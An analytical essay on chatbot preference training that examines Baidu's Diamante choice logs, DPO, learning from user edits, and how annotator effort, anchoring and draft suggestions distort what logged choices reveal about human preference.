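Lu and colleagues' main claim is that engagingness improved by 50%, from 1.240 to 1.860. Training on the demonstrations alone, without the rejected candidates, produced 0.36 of the 0.62-point gain. Joint training added the other 0.26, a total of 13 rating points over 50 conversations. It added much less to coherence, where the demonstrations had already brought the chatbot close to the top of the scale.

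In the 2023 version of the paper, crowdworkers also compared self-chats from the two trained chatbots. They preferred the jointly trained chatbot in 74% of cases and the imitation-only one in 4%, and saw no difference in 22%. This is stronger evidence than the difference in average ratings, because each worker judged the two side by side.

The other tests compare the finished chatbot with rivals and don't isolate the effect of the preference loss. In a static test, each model wrote one reply to each of 100 conversations from the test set. Diamante's chatbot scored 1.93 for engagingness, against 1.56 for the original PLATO-XL and 1.83 for the annotators' own replies. Lu and colleagues examined the 14 cases in which the chatbot beat the annotator. They suggest that people find it hard to be engaging in every line of a long conversation, and that reranking helps the chatbot avoid its weaker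 replies.

Beating a human reference is less impressive than it sounds. LaMDA also outscored crowdworkers for interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to write well. Baidu's annotators had more training, but they were writing lines to keep a conversation going, and the chatbot could choose the best of 20 responses.

Baidu's in-house data specialists also talked with the Diamante chatbot and four commercial ones on 20 common topics, for 7 to 14 rounds each. Diamante scored 1.90 for engagingness, ahead of Tmall Genie (1.25), Xiao AI (1.20), Microsoft's XiaoIce (1.15) and Apple's Siri (0.75). The crowdworkers who rated the conversations didn't see the chatbots' names, but the specialists who did the chatting worked for Baidu, which developed Diamante. Siri's low score is unsurprising, since Apple designed it mainly to carry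 out commands.

The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42 to 0.47), so any single rating is unreliable, but the averages are less affected.

Lu and colleagues also used the data and the method to train CDial-GPT, a much smaller model with 104 million parameters. Its engagingness in self-chat rose from 0.140 to 0.480. The candidates in the log came from PLATO-XL, so the data are evidently of some use to a model that didn't generate them. But CDial-GPT still conversed poorly, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the preference loss.

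The chatbot did worse on one automatic measure after Diamante training, with the proportion of distinct words in its replies falling from 32.8% to 28.5%. The proportion in the annotators' replies was 33.4%. Lu and colleagues reasonably treat human ratings as the better guide, and longer replies can lower this proportion by themselves. The drop still hints that the more engaging chatbot may use a narrower vocabulary.

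### Two changes in one comparison

The two trained versions differ in both their training loss and their rule for picking a reply, so comparing them measures the combined effect of both changes. The jointly trained version adds the preference loss and returns the reply with the highest score, while the other version returns the reply with the highest generation probability.

High probability is a poor guide to a reply's quality, as Lu and colleagues argue when they explain why pre-trained chatbots are dull. An earlier experiment by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), reported in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, supports this. Five judges per pair chose between two machine-written replies in 1,000 pairs. The probability that a dialogue model assigned to the replies predicted the judges' preference only 54% of the time, little better than the 50% expected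 by chance.

Some of the extra 0.26 points may therefore come simply from no longer choosing the most probable reply, since even a random pick from the 20 might have been livelier. The preference loss may also have improved the replies themselves, because the generator and the scorer share a network.

Two more runs would separate these effects. In the first, the jointly trained chatbot would answer without reranking. Any gain over the imitation-only version under the same picking rule would then have to come from better writing. In the second, the scorer would rank the imitation-only version's replies, which would measure the value of the scorer alone. Lu and colleagues report neither run, so their results are stronger evidence for the whole package than for the preference loss in particular.

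### Human writing as a shortcut

Because annotators wrote or altered about 82% of the final replies, the scorer may have learned mainly to recognize human writing.

The random replies prevent the crudest form of this shortcut. Lu and colleagues draw them from the dataset, so most are presumably also written by humans. A scorer that gave 1 to human replies and 0 to machine replies would then score H and R equally and put R above M. Its preference loss would be 0.77, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every reply the same score.

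The shortcut works if the scorer also uses relevance. A scorer could start every reply at −2, add 3 points if the reply fits the context and add 1 point if it looks human. H fits and looks human, so it gets 2. M fits but looks machine-made, so it gets 1. R looks human but doesn't fit, so it gets −1. These are the scores from the worked example, with the same low loss of 0.16. But this scorer gives any two relevant machine-written replies the same score, so it can't predict which one a person would prefer.

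Gao and colleagues trained a scorer on nearly the same mixture, using Reddit comments, and their results suggest that the worry is realistic. They first trained a scorer to rank real replies above random ones, and it did so in 84% of new pairs. When the alternative was a machine-written reply, it ranked the human one higher only 41% of the time. Training against random replies had taught it to recognize relevance, but the machine-written replies were relevant too.

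They then added pairs of human and machine-written replies to the training data. The new scorer picked the human reply 88% of the time against a machine reply and 86% of the time against a random comment. But it predicted which of two human replies had drawn more reactions only 52% to 56% of the time, depending on the type of reaction. Training it to recognize human, relevant text did almost nothing to help it predict which human replies people responded to. When Gao and colleagues trained scorers directly on a type of reaction, those scorers were right about that type 68% to 76% of the time.

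#### What Diamante's 54.4% leaves unknown

The scorer in Diamante could be an imperfect detector of human writing with no other skill. It isn't a perfect detector, because that would find nearly all of the 81% of test replies that annotators had revised or rewritten, and would far exceed 54.4%.

Reporting accuracy separately for each type of annotator action would help settle the matter, especially for replies that annotators selected unchanged. PLATO-XL generated every reply in the list for those turns, so a scorer can't use human wording to identify the selected one. A scorer with no information about preference would pick the selected reply about one time in seven. The test set contains roughly 1,270 such turns, enough to measure accuracy to within a few percentage points.

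Lu and colleagues don't report the scorer's accuracy on selected replies in their 2022 preprint or in the version published in 2023. It can't be worked out from the overall accuracy of 54.4%, which is consistent with any value from 0% to 100%. The scorer could reach 54.4% by ranking none of the selected replies first and getting 67% of the revised and rewritten ones right, or by getting every selected reply right and only 44% of the others.

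#### Joint training without any choices

Lu and colleagues understate how relevant one experiment in the 2023 version is to this question. They applied joint training to DuSinc, an existing Chinese dialogue dataset in which no annotator had chosen among candidates. They used PLATO-XL to generate a rival for each human reply afterwards and assumed that the human reply was better. Crowdworkers compared single replies from models with and without joint training in 100 test contexts. They preferred the jointly trained model in 39% of cases and the other in 9%, with 52% ties.

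Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works on other data. It is also evidence that joint training can help when the data contain no implicit preference signal. Nobody saw or rejected the DuSinc candidates, so anything the scorer learned came from the difference between human and machine replies. The gain in Diamante may come at least partly from the same difference.

The larger margin on Diamante, 74% against 4%, is not clear evidence that real choices add value. Workers there compared whole conversations, in which small differences can build up over many lines, and the two datasets differ in other ways. A cleaner test would keep Diamante's conversations but replace the displayed candidates with new ones that no annotator had seen. If the chatbot performed just as well, the choices would have added nothing beyond the demonstrations.

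#### Safety under attack

A test of safety has the same weakness. Annotators elicited unsafe replies from PLATO-XL on sensitive topics and edited each one to make it safe, producing 1,000 pairs. The Diamante chatbot ranked the safe reply first in 81% of pairs, and PLATO-XL did so in 3%. Because people had edited only the safe replies, a model that only detected human wording would also score well.

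Lu and colleagues also had the Diamante chatbot write its own replies in 100 of these contexts, and crowdworkers judged 76% of them safe. This is better evidence, because the replies contained no human wording. But the 0% baseline for PLATO-XL is misleading. The annotators had collected these contexts because PLATO-XL had answered them badly, and the same model would probably have produced some safe replies on a second attempt.

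#### Is the shortcut harmful?

A scorer that recognizes human writing can still be useful for reranking, because some machine-written replies sound more human than others and people may prefer those. Gao and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. A scorer based only on Reddit reactions matched the judges' choices 63% of the time. Multiplying its score by a second score for how human the reply seemed raised this to 79%. Human-likeness evidently helped predict preference, at least for a dialogue model from 2020, whose flaws were often obvious.

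More recent evidence is less favourable. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge stories, at first by contrasting human-written stories directly with machine-written ones. Training converged quickly, but the models performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text, but they give no figures for these preliminary runs, so the size of the problem is unclear.

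Xia and colleagues made the two sides of each pair more alike by having language models write both, so a reward model can't separate them by detecting which one a human wrote. They gave two models the same opening of a story but showed only one of them how the human author had continued it. They labelled that model's version as the better one. The label is still an assumption, which they checked on only 20 pairs.

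It is also becoming less certain that people prefer human writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that annotators tended to favour human text when they could clearly identify it and machine text when they couldn't. In several datasets where they were poor at telling the two apart, they preferred the machine text in at least two thirds of cases. Even for emotional questions, where the researchers expected people to value a human answer, three of the four annotators preferred the machine's.

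This is a bigger problem for the DuSinc procedure than for Diamante. In Diamante, an annotator who writes a new reply has rejected seven displayed candidates, which is at least some evidence that the new reply is better. In DuSinc, a developer generates the competing replies afterwards, so the claim that the human reply is better depends entirely on people writing better than the model. That was a fair assumption for PLATO-XL in small talk but would be risky for a current chatbot.

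### How developers train on preferences now

Diamante's scores are for Chinese chatbots in 2022. PLATO-XL started without any preference training, so it had a lot of room to improve. Current chatbots have usually been through several rounds of such training before anyone collects new choices between their responses, so the same method is unlikely to produce another 50% gain in engagingness.

Open projects now tend to separate the steps that Diamante combined. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations, collect preference pairs, and then either train a reward model or apply DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes DPO's appeal to its being easier to implement and more stable to train than reinforcement learning. In the standard DPO procedure, both replies in a pair come from the reference model, so the comparison is not between human and machine text.

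The labels often come from a machine too. In one method, which Xia and colleagues describe as widely used, one language model writes two texts for the same prompt and another picks the better one. This method seems to have supplied more than half of their roughly 100,000 pairs, since their three methods based on human-written stories account for only about 46,000. They trained two reward models on the pairs, each starting from an open language model with about 8 billion parameters. On a test with one preferred story and three rejected ones, the better reward model picked the preferred story 75.0% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing model they tried, reached 66.3%, and guessing would give 25%.

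Reranking is still used despite these changes. Xia and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 16 generated stories, much as Diamante picks the best of 20 replies. Diamante's log provided preference pairs without extra annotation. Machine labelling is now another cheap source of such pairs, although its labels reflect a language model's choices rather than people's. A choice log collected with a current chatbot could still be valuable, because annotators would probably accept more candidates unchanged, which would give more comparisons between machine-written replies.

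## What does an edited reply add to a choice?

An edit gives evidence of what was wrong with the original reply and what would have been better, neither of which a choice log records. The words the person changed show where the reply fell short, the words they kept were at least tolerable, and the finished text is an example of a reply they would accept, even if the chatbot never offered it.

Berger, Exel and colleagues studied edits to machine translations in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024). In an ordinary comparison, a person judges between two existing texts. An editor writes the second text to improve on the first, so the preference comes before the second text. Berger and colleagues call such preferences reliable "by construction". That is a little strong, since people sometimes make a text worse, but an editor at least has to read the passage they are changing. Comparisons have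 also worked poorly in translation, where earlier research found that people agreed less when ranking two translations than when scoring them on a five-point scale.

### Three signals from one edit

Suppose a chatbot drafts this reply to the owner of the cat with hairballs:

"Hairballs are dangerous. Take him to the vet today."

An annotator changes it to:

"Hairballs are common. Take him to the vet if he stops eating."

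A developer can derive three training signals from this edit:

- **A text to imitate.** The edited reply can serve as a demonstration.
- **A preference pair.** The edited reply ranks above the original.
- **A cost.** The amount of editing measures how far the original reply was from acceptable.

The usual measure of how much an edit changes a reply is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Here the annotator replaced "dangerous" with "common" and "today" with "if", then added "he", "stops" and "eating", so the distance is 5, counting whole words and ignoring punctuation. Dividing by the nine words of the original gives 0.56. This ratio can exceed 1 when an annotator rewrites a short reply as a long one.

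Each signal leaves out some information about the edit. Imitation doesn't use the original reply. Edit distance measures only how much the text changed, not what the new text says. A preference pair includes both texts but doesn't record how much work the edit took.

If the annotator sends the reply unchanged, it still provides a demonstration and shows zero editing effort, but it doesn't provide a pair of original and edited replies. Unchanged replies can make up much of a log. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, from Microsoft's translation of its software into Russian, editors left 57% of the training examples untouched. In a German dataset based on Wikipedia, editors left only 6% untouched.

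### What each signal can teach

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three signals within one protocol. In the offline phase, the developer trains a chatbot on a log of contexts, replies from an existing chatbot and the users' edited versions. In the online phase, the new chatbot answers a limited number of requests and users edit its replies. The aim is to keep the total amount of editing low. The chatbot may keep adapting during this phase, but there are too few requests for another full round of training.

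The training objective is the one behind DPO, including the penalty for moving away from the old chatbot, but the reward is the negative of the average amount of editing. The "best" chatbot is therefore one whose replies need little editing, which isn't quite the same as one whose replies people like.

The analysis also needs assumptions about how people edit. The main one is a balance equation. For any two replies A and B,

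P(user turns A into B) / P(user turns B into A) = p*(B) / p*(A)

where p* is the probability under the best chatbot. If that chatbot would write B three times as often as A, then users who see A turn it into B three times as often as users who see B turn it into A. Misra and colleagues show that logged pairs then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with expected editing costs in place of scores. This justifies using DPO even though a person wrote one of the two replies.

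They also assume that a user will edit any initial reply into the single best reply with probability at least γ. This is a strong assumption for open conversation, where many wordings are equally good and a user is unlikely to arrive at a particular one. γ is easier to interpret as a measure of how thoroughly people edit.

Misra and colleagues prove that editing closes at least a share γ of the gap between the old chatbot's replies and the best chatbot's. At most a tenth of the gap remains when γ is 0.9, but up to nine tenths may remain when it is 0.1. A chatbot that imitates the edited texts is left with the same remaining gap, and a longer log doesn't remove it from the guarantee.

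The guarantee for DPO has no such floor. A half-finished edit still improves the reply, so the pair can be informative even when the edited version is poor. DPO instead depends on coverage, meaning the logged pairs must be varied enough to distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one. It needs more data as coverage gets worse.

To learn from the amount of editing, the developer trains a model to predict how much editing a reply will need, then uses reinforcement learning to find replies predicted to need little. The method's guarantee does not depend on the balance equation or γ. It does require that the old chatbot wrote the good kind of reply reasonably often and that the amount of editing follows a simple pattern. To guard against bad predictions, the analysis uses the most editing that any model consistent with the log would predict, so the chatbot gains nothing from replies about which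 the log has little evidence. This maximum is generally impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues did not run the method.

Imitation can thus do best when users edit thoroughly, DPO when the log covers the relevant differences, and cost when editing effort is easy to predict. But the theorems give amounts of data that are sufficient, not necessary, so comparing them suggests which method to try first without proving that another would do worse.

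#### Combining the signals

Misra and colleagues combine signals in two ways. The first, early ensembling, adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss and trains one chatbot on the sum. This resembles Diamante's joint objective, with the DPO loss in place of the scorer's loss.

Late ensembling trains several chatbots and chooses among them during use. After each has had one turn, the system gives every chatbot this score and uses the one with the lowest:

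average editing cost so far − α × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the current round, n is the number of replies that chatbot has given, and α sets how much the system explores. Suppose α is 0.1 and, by round 100, one chatbot has averaged 0.30 over 80 replies and another 0.35 over 5. Their scores are 0.276 and 0.254. The second chatbot gets another try because its score is lower, even though its average is worse, since five replies are too few to rule it out.

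### Results with simulated users

Every user in Misra and colleagues' experiments is a language model. No person edited anything, either in the training logs or in the tests.

The two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Qwen 3 32B simulated the user, editing replies from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to fit a hidden list of preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The list varied with the type of document. The logs contain 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails for each of two kinds of user. A "strong" user applied every preference on the list, while a "weak" user applied a random subset each time.

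The table gives the average amount of editing per reply, relative to the reply's length, over 200 new requests. Lower is better. Each column uses a training log from a different user, and the test user was always strong.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
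| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. Misra and colleagues apparently calculated this gap for each of three runs and then averaged the results, so it can be larger than the gaps between the averages in the table.

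As the theory predicts, imitation nearly halved the cost of summaries when it learned from thorough edits and barely reduced it when it learned from partial ones. DPO beat imitation on both weak logs, although the result for summaries is unclear because imitation's cost varied a lot between runs. On the strong summary log, DPO did worse than no training. Both DPO and early ensembling tended to produce chatbots that repeated themselves up to the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring.

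Misra and colleagues favour late ensembling because it has the smallest worst gap, but the difference is tiny: 0.159, against 0.161 for early ensembling, which is far less than the variation between runs. Late ensembling also doesn't have the lowest cost in any setting. When Llama 3.3 70B played the test user instead, the worst gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, again too close to tell the two methods apart. The results are much stronger evidence for combining signals than for any particular way of combining them.

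Berger and colleagues compared ways of training a multilingual model on Russian edits made by people, using an automatic metric to score its translations out of 100. Before training, the model often translated its own instructions and scored 65.1. Preference training alone, with a variant of DPO, raised the score only to 72.9, while imitation alone raised it to 93.6. Imitation followed by a combined imitation and preference loss reached 94.8. Preference training only moves two texts apart in probability, so it can leave both unlikely. A model that can't yet do the task has to learn it from demonstrations first. In German, which the model could already translate, preference training alone scored about as well as imitation, and the combination again scored slightly higher.

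### Putting the preference into words

Misra and colleagues retrain the chatbot. Gao and colleagues, whose 2024 paper supplied the tasks for that work, changed only the model's instructions. They argued that fine-tuning GPT-4 separately for millions of users would be very expensive and could invalidate the results of the safety tests that developers run before release.

The CIPHER method stores written descriptions of a user's preferences. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier documents and retrieves the description saved with each. If it retrieves several, a language model merges them into one. CIPHER adds the description to the prompt, the chatbot writes a reply, and the user edits it. If the user changes very little, CIPHER saves the description it used. Otherwise, it prompts the language model to infer a preference that would explain the edit and saves the result.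 Users can read and correct these descriptions, which they can't do with a model's parameters.

GPT-4 played both the writer and the user, whose hidden preferences included news told as a playful story for small children and structured, respectful emails to a superior. Over 200 summaries, the best version of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance from 48,269 tokens (words or pieces of words) without learning to 32,974, or by almost a third. For emails, the total fell from 31,103 to 8,391, or by 73%. When the chatbot was given the true preferences, the totals were only 6,573 and 1,851, so CIPHER missed much of what the user wanted. Tying preferences to the type of document clearly helped, because a simpler method that inferred one description from the early edits and applied it to all later summaries had a total of 65,218, higher than with no learning.

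Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a mixed set of 20 summaries. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But the researchers had told them which preference to edit for, so the test measured how well the summaries fitted a given description. It couldn't show whether CIPHER can work out what people want from edits they make for themselves.

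A successor, *PREDICT* (2024), refined the inference. It generates a candidate text from the preference inferred so far and compares it with the user's text. Any difference indicates what the inferred preference still lacks. *PREDICT* also splits compound preferences into parts and checks each one. In one test, adding a candidate for comparison improved results by 2.3% on average.

The more important follow-up, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), tested people as well as a simulated user. It used simplified methods without CIPHER's search for similar documents. When GPT-4o simulated the user, learning from edits beat the baseline after a single example. Gröner and Chiou then asked people to adapt ten summaries for either young children or busy managers. Showing the chatbot these people's past edits brought no significant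 improvement. Written preferences seemed to help, but everyone in that group appeared to be simply cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth its extra computation.

One inferred preference explains part of the failure. The language model correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary significantly but didn't record any lengths, so later summaries didn't get shorter. GPT-4o's edits were easier to learn from because they were more extreme and more consistent. The study had only 30 people after exclusions, with 8 to 13 in each group, and a fuller version of CIPHER might have done better. Still, the study is a good reason not to expect the 31% or 73% savings from real users, and the same doubt applies to Misra and colleagues' results.

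### What an edit leaves out

People don't always edit faults they can tolerate. Gröner and Chiou's participants rated how well each summary suited its audience, from 0 to 100, before editing it. Less suitable summaries got more editing, but the correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.32. A participant might have left a summary untouched because it was good or because they didn't want to bother, particularly since participants were told not to spend too long on each one.

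Misra and colleagues' weak user imitates this behaviour only in part. It skips preferences at random, so every preference eventually appears in the log. But if people always put up with a long-winded opening, their edits will never reveal that they dislike it. The cost measure counts only the faults that people fix, so the theory's "best" chatbot would keep writing long-winded openings.

Edit distance also measures the size of a correction, not its importance. If an annotator changes "give him 50 ml" to "give him 5 ml", the distance is 1, although the original could have harmed the cat. Turning a sound paragraph into bullet points might give a distance of 20. A chatbot trained to reduce edit distance would therefore prioritize layout. Preference pairs don't solve the problem, because each edit gives one pair, however serious the mistake was. Misra and colleagues' analysis allows other measures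 of distance, so a developer could give extra weight to changed numbers or negations, but someone would have to decide which changes are serious.

The remaining difficulty is that editors keep most of the machine's wording. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon that people had produced by correcting an older system's output. The edited text was closer to the old system's version than to a newer model's in 55% of cases, and closer to the newer model's in 24%. The edits still contained useful corrections, mostly of style, but the edited translations were usually worse overall than the newer model's.

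Standard training on these edits barely helped the newer model. Imitation raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points. Dhaipule and colleagues raised it by 14.9 points with a method that keeps the model close to its own translations. The method tends to make both the original and the edited text less likely, with a larger drop for the original, so the model learns what the editor was correcting without copying the edited text. A language model did the quality checks, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Accuracy fell somewhat in both evaluations.

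This is consistent with Berger and colleagues' success with imitation, because their edited texts were better than what their model could write, at least in Russian, while Amazon's edited texts were worse than what its model could write. A log of edits therefore becomes less useful as a source of demonstrations when the developer moves to a stronger model. It can also be misleading when used to test a model. The two methods that most improved Amazon's translations produced the output furthest from the old edited versions in edit distance, because that output had moved away from the old system's wording.

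Translation is a favourable case because the source text limits how different two good versions can be, whereas two good replies in conversation can have nothing in common. An annotator who edits the advice about the vet shows how to give that advice better, but not whether the owner would rather have heard about a hairball remedy or been asked the cat's age. A choice among seven candidates can cover those alternatives, though only roughly. Revising a candidate in Diamante can give both kinds of evidence.

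## When does an annotator's choice fail to show what the annotator prefers?

To conclude from a choice log that an annotator preferred the third candidate reply to the other six, a developer has to make four assumptions about the moment of the click:

- The annotator read all seven candidates.
- They compared the candidates on quality.
- They were free to take any option, and no option cost them more than another.
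- They followed their own taste.

If all four assumptions hold, the click shows the annotator's preference, apart from random mistakes that tend to cancel out over many turns. A false assumption can do more harm because it may push many choices in the same direction, and collecting more data then only makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

### The cost of a better reply

Selecting a candidate takes a click, while rewriting can take a minute of thought and typing. Suppose the annotator values the best candidate at 6 and the reply they would write themselves at 8. If the effort of writing lowers the value of their own reply by 3, it is worth only 5 to them, so they send the candidate. The log records the candidate as chosen, although the annotator thinks their own reply is better.

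The choice formula that Jeon and colleagues applied to human acts can include this cost. If v is the value of an option to the annotator and k is its cost in effort, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^(β·(v(c) − k(c))) / (the sum of e^(β·(v − k)) over all the options)

With β = 1 and only these two options, the annotator sends the candidate 73% of the time. If writing took no effort, they would send it only 12% of the time.

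A reward model fitted to such choices learns a reply's value minus the effort of writing it. Even if a developer could record both texts every time, including the reply the annotator only had in mind, training with the Bradley-Terry formula would adjust the two scores until they predicted the observed 73%. That happens when the candidate scores 1 point higher, although its true value is 2 points lower. The developer couldn't detect this error from the choices alone, because a reply worth 5 that took no effort to write would produce the same 73%.

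The same ambiguity arises in inverse decision-making research on perception. In one simulation in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), responses to distant targets fall short, which could be because the simulated person is saving effort or because they expect targets to be nearer. The responses alone barely distinguish between the two explanations. When the researchers fixed one factor at its true value, they could estimate the other considerably more accurately.

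Unlike the example, Diamante's log has no preference pairs in which a candidate beats the reply an annotator might have written, because an annotator who selects a candidate doesn't write a reply. Replies written from scratch therefore appear only as winners, which makes it even easier for a scorer to succeed by recognizing human writing. The selected candidate still becomes a demonstration, so the chatbot learns to imitate a reply worth 6.

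Effort can also lead an annotator to choose the worse of two logged candidates. Suppose candidate A is worth 6 points and candidate B is worth 5, and the annotator could revise either into a reply worth 8. Revising A takes effort equivalent to 2.5 points, while revising B takes 1. Revising B therefore leaves the annotator with 7 points, compared with 5.5 for revising A and 6 for sending A unchanged, so the annotator revises B. A developer could extract 225,000 extra pairs from Diamante's revisions, but those pairs are reliable only if this doesn't happen often.

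A rewrite is better evidence of an annotator's preference than a selection. If writing a new reply takes effort equivalent to 3 points, an annotator who writes one probably thinks it is at least 3 points better than the best candidate. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this preference the same way as one that took no effort to express.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures and planted errors among them. All the workers had to say whether each figure was correct, and a randomly chosen half also had to type the right value whenever they said a figure was wrong.

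The extra typing had a small but clear effect, making people call fewer figures wrong. They let more errors through, as the formula predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. Copying one number from a table is much less work than composing a reply, so the effect may be larger in dialogue.

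### Anchoring on a suggestion

An annotator who saves effort knows that they could write something better, but anchoring shifts an annotator's judgement or writing towards a suggestion they have already seen. In the formula, the value v then depends on which suggestions the annotator saw, so the same person could value the same reply differently after seeing another list.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI-suggested labels affect annotators' choices, using 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about health and vaccination and chose labels from a list of 20, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions displayed as plain text, as text that named AI as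 the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

The majority of workers chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but 81% to 87% when they had them. Highlighting increased unanimity the most. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighting. Workers with suggestions weren't faster, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so saving time probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

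In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift among four policy experts who assigned topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions, choosing from 20 topics for every paragraph. With suggestions, their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement. Agreement rose for all four experts, but by only 3 percentage points for one and by 55 for another. Unlike Schroeder and colleagues' workers, the experts also worked much faster with suggestions, covering 225 words a minute instead of 96 (excluding one expert whom interruptions had slowed down).

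A suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked, so more agreement with a machine doesn't necessarily mean more error. But an earlier stage of the same study hints that suggestions can also keep people from noticing what is missing. Two experts who drew up a list of topics unaided ended with 27, while two who started from GPT-4's list mostly grouped or removed its entries and ended with 12. GPT-4 had missed five topics that the four experts later agreed to include, among them policing and surveillance. By analogy, if all seven candidates ignore an important point about the sick cat, an annotator may not think of it either.

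Other results suggest that annotators remain critical of suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), one group of students accepted 73% of a model's suggestions in one round and 72% in the next, while another accepted 68% and then 69%. Both groups corrected many of the model's errors. Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. Neither result rules out anchoring, because suggestions can have a constant influence from the first screen onwards, but both are evidence against the idea that annotators gradually stop checking.

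In both studies by Schroeder and Choi and their colleagues, people chose labels from a fixed list. People writing a reply have many more options, so the percentages don't carry over to Diamante.

### What people do with drafted replies

More direct evidence comes from medicine. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer doctors to answer messages from invented patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160.

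The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content. Their mix of topics wasn't detectably different from the drafts', but it was clearly different from that of the replies doctors wrote themselves. Compared with the doctors' own replies, the drafts offered more education and advice on self-care, and less often told the patient to come in or said what the doctor would do. Agreement between doctors about the content of a reply rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessment as well as its wording.

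A developer who treated the edited replies as preferred would conclude that doctors like long, educational answers. Doctors may like them when they don't have to type them. They may also have been anchored on the draft, or have stopped editing once the text was good enough, since the task was to make each draft clinically acceptable. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Effort alone doesn't explain well why doctors left out an instruction to come in, since adding one takes only a few words.

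In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023), 120 people played a legislator's staff and answered three emails from constituents. Those who could request a full draft from GPT-3 finished in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for those without help. The group with drafts sent them unedited in 26% of cases and discarded them in fewer than 2%. About three quarters of their final text came from the drafts.

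Another 40 participants could call up lists of five suggested sentences, a setup closer to Diamante's menu. They saved no significant time and took only about half of their final text from suggestions. People evidently rely on suggestions less when the suggestions save them less effort. This is reassuring for Diamante, where replies are so short that annotators could easily write a new one and often did.

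The length of a reply seems to follow the length of the AI draft, whether shorter or longer. Fu and colleagues note that shorter replies may explain part of the time saved with full drafts. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on mobile phones, full drafts made replies less varied and 77% longer than those people wrote without AI. A reward model trained on such replies could learn a "preferred" length that came from the drafting model's settings.

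Clinicians with real patients accept AI drafts less readily, though the evidence is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used drafts infrequently and nearly always had to edit them. At the hospital in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the draft as a template in 58% of cases. Physicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. They wrote faster, but spent the time they saved on reading.

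Which parts of a draft people edit may matter more than how much they edit. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. If that pattern is common, unchanged words are good evidence of preference only in the parts a person cares about. For example, a doctor who leaves in "I hope you are feeling well" may not prefer replies that begin that way.

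### Order, unread candidates and poor lists

Explicit comparisons give some idea of how much the order of replies on the screen matters. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which predates the Nvidia collection described above, annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The reply they read last may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have supplied the second reply more often. In Nvidia's larger successor, Wang and colleagues found almost no average preference for either position, but a slight preference for the first reply in programming tasks.

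These figures can't separate the effect of a reply's position from the effect of its quality. A cleaner test is to show people the same pair in both orders and count how often their choice depends on the order, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with 15 pairs of replies for each instruction.

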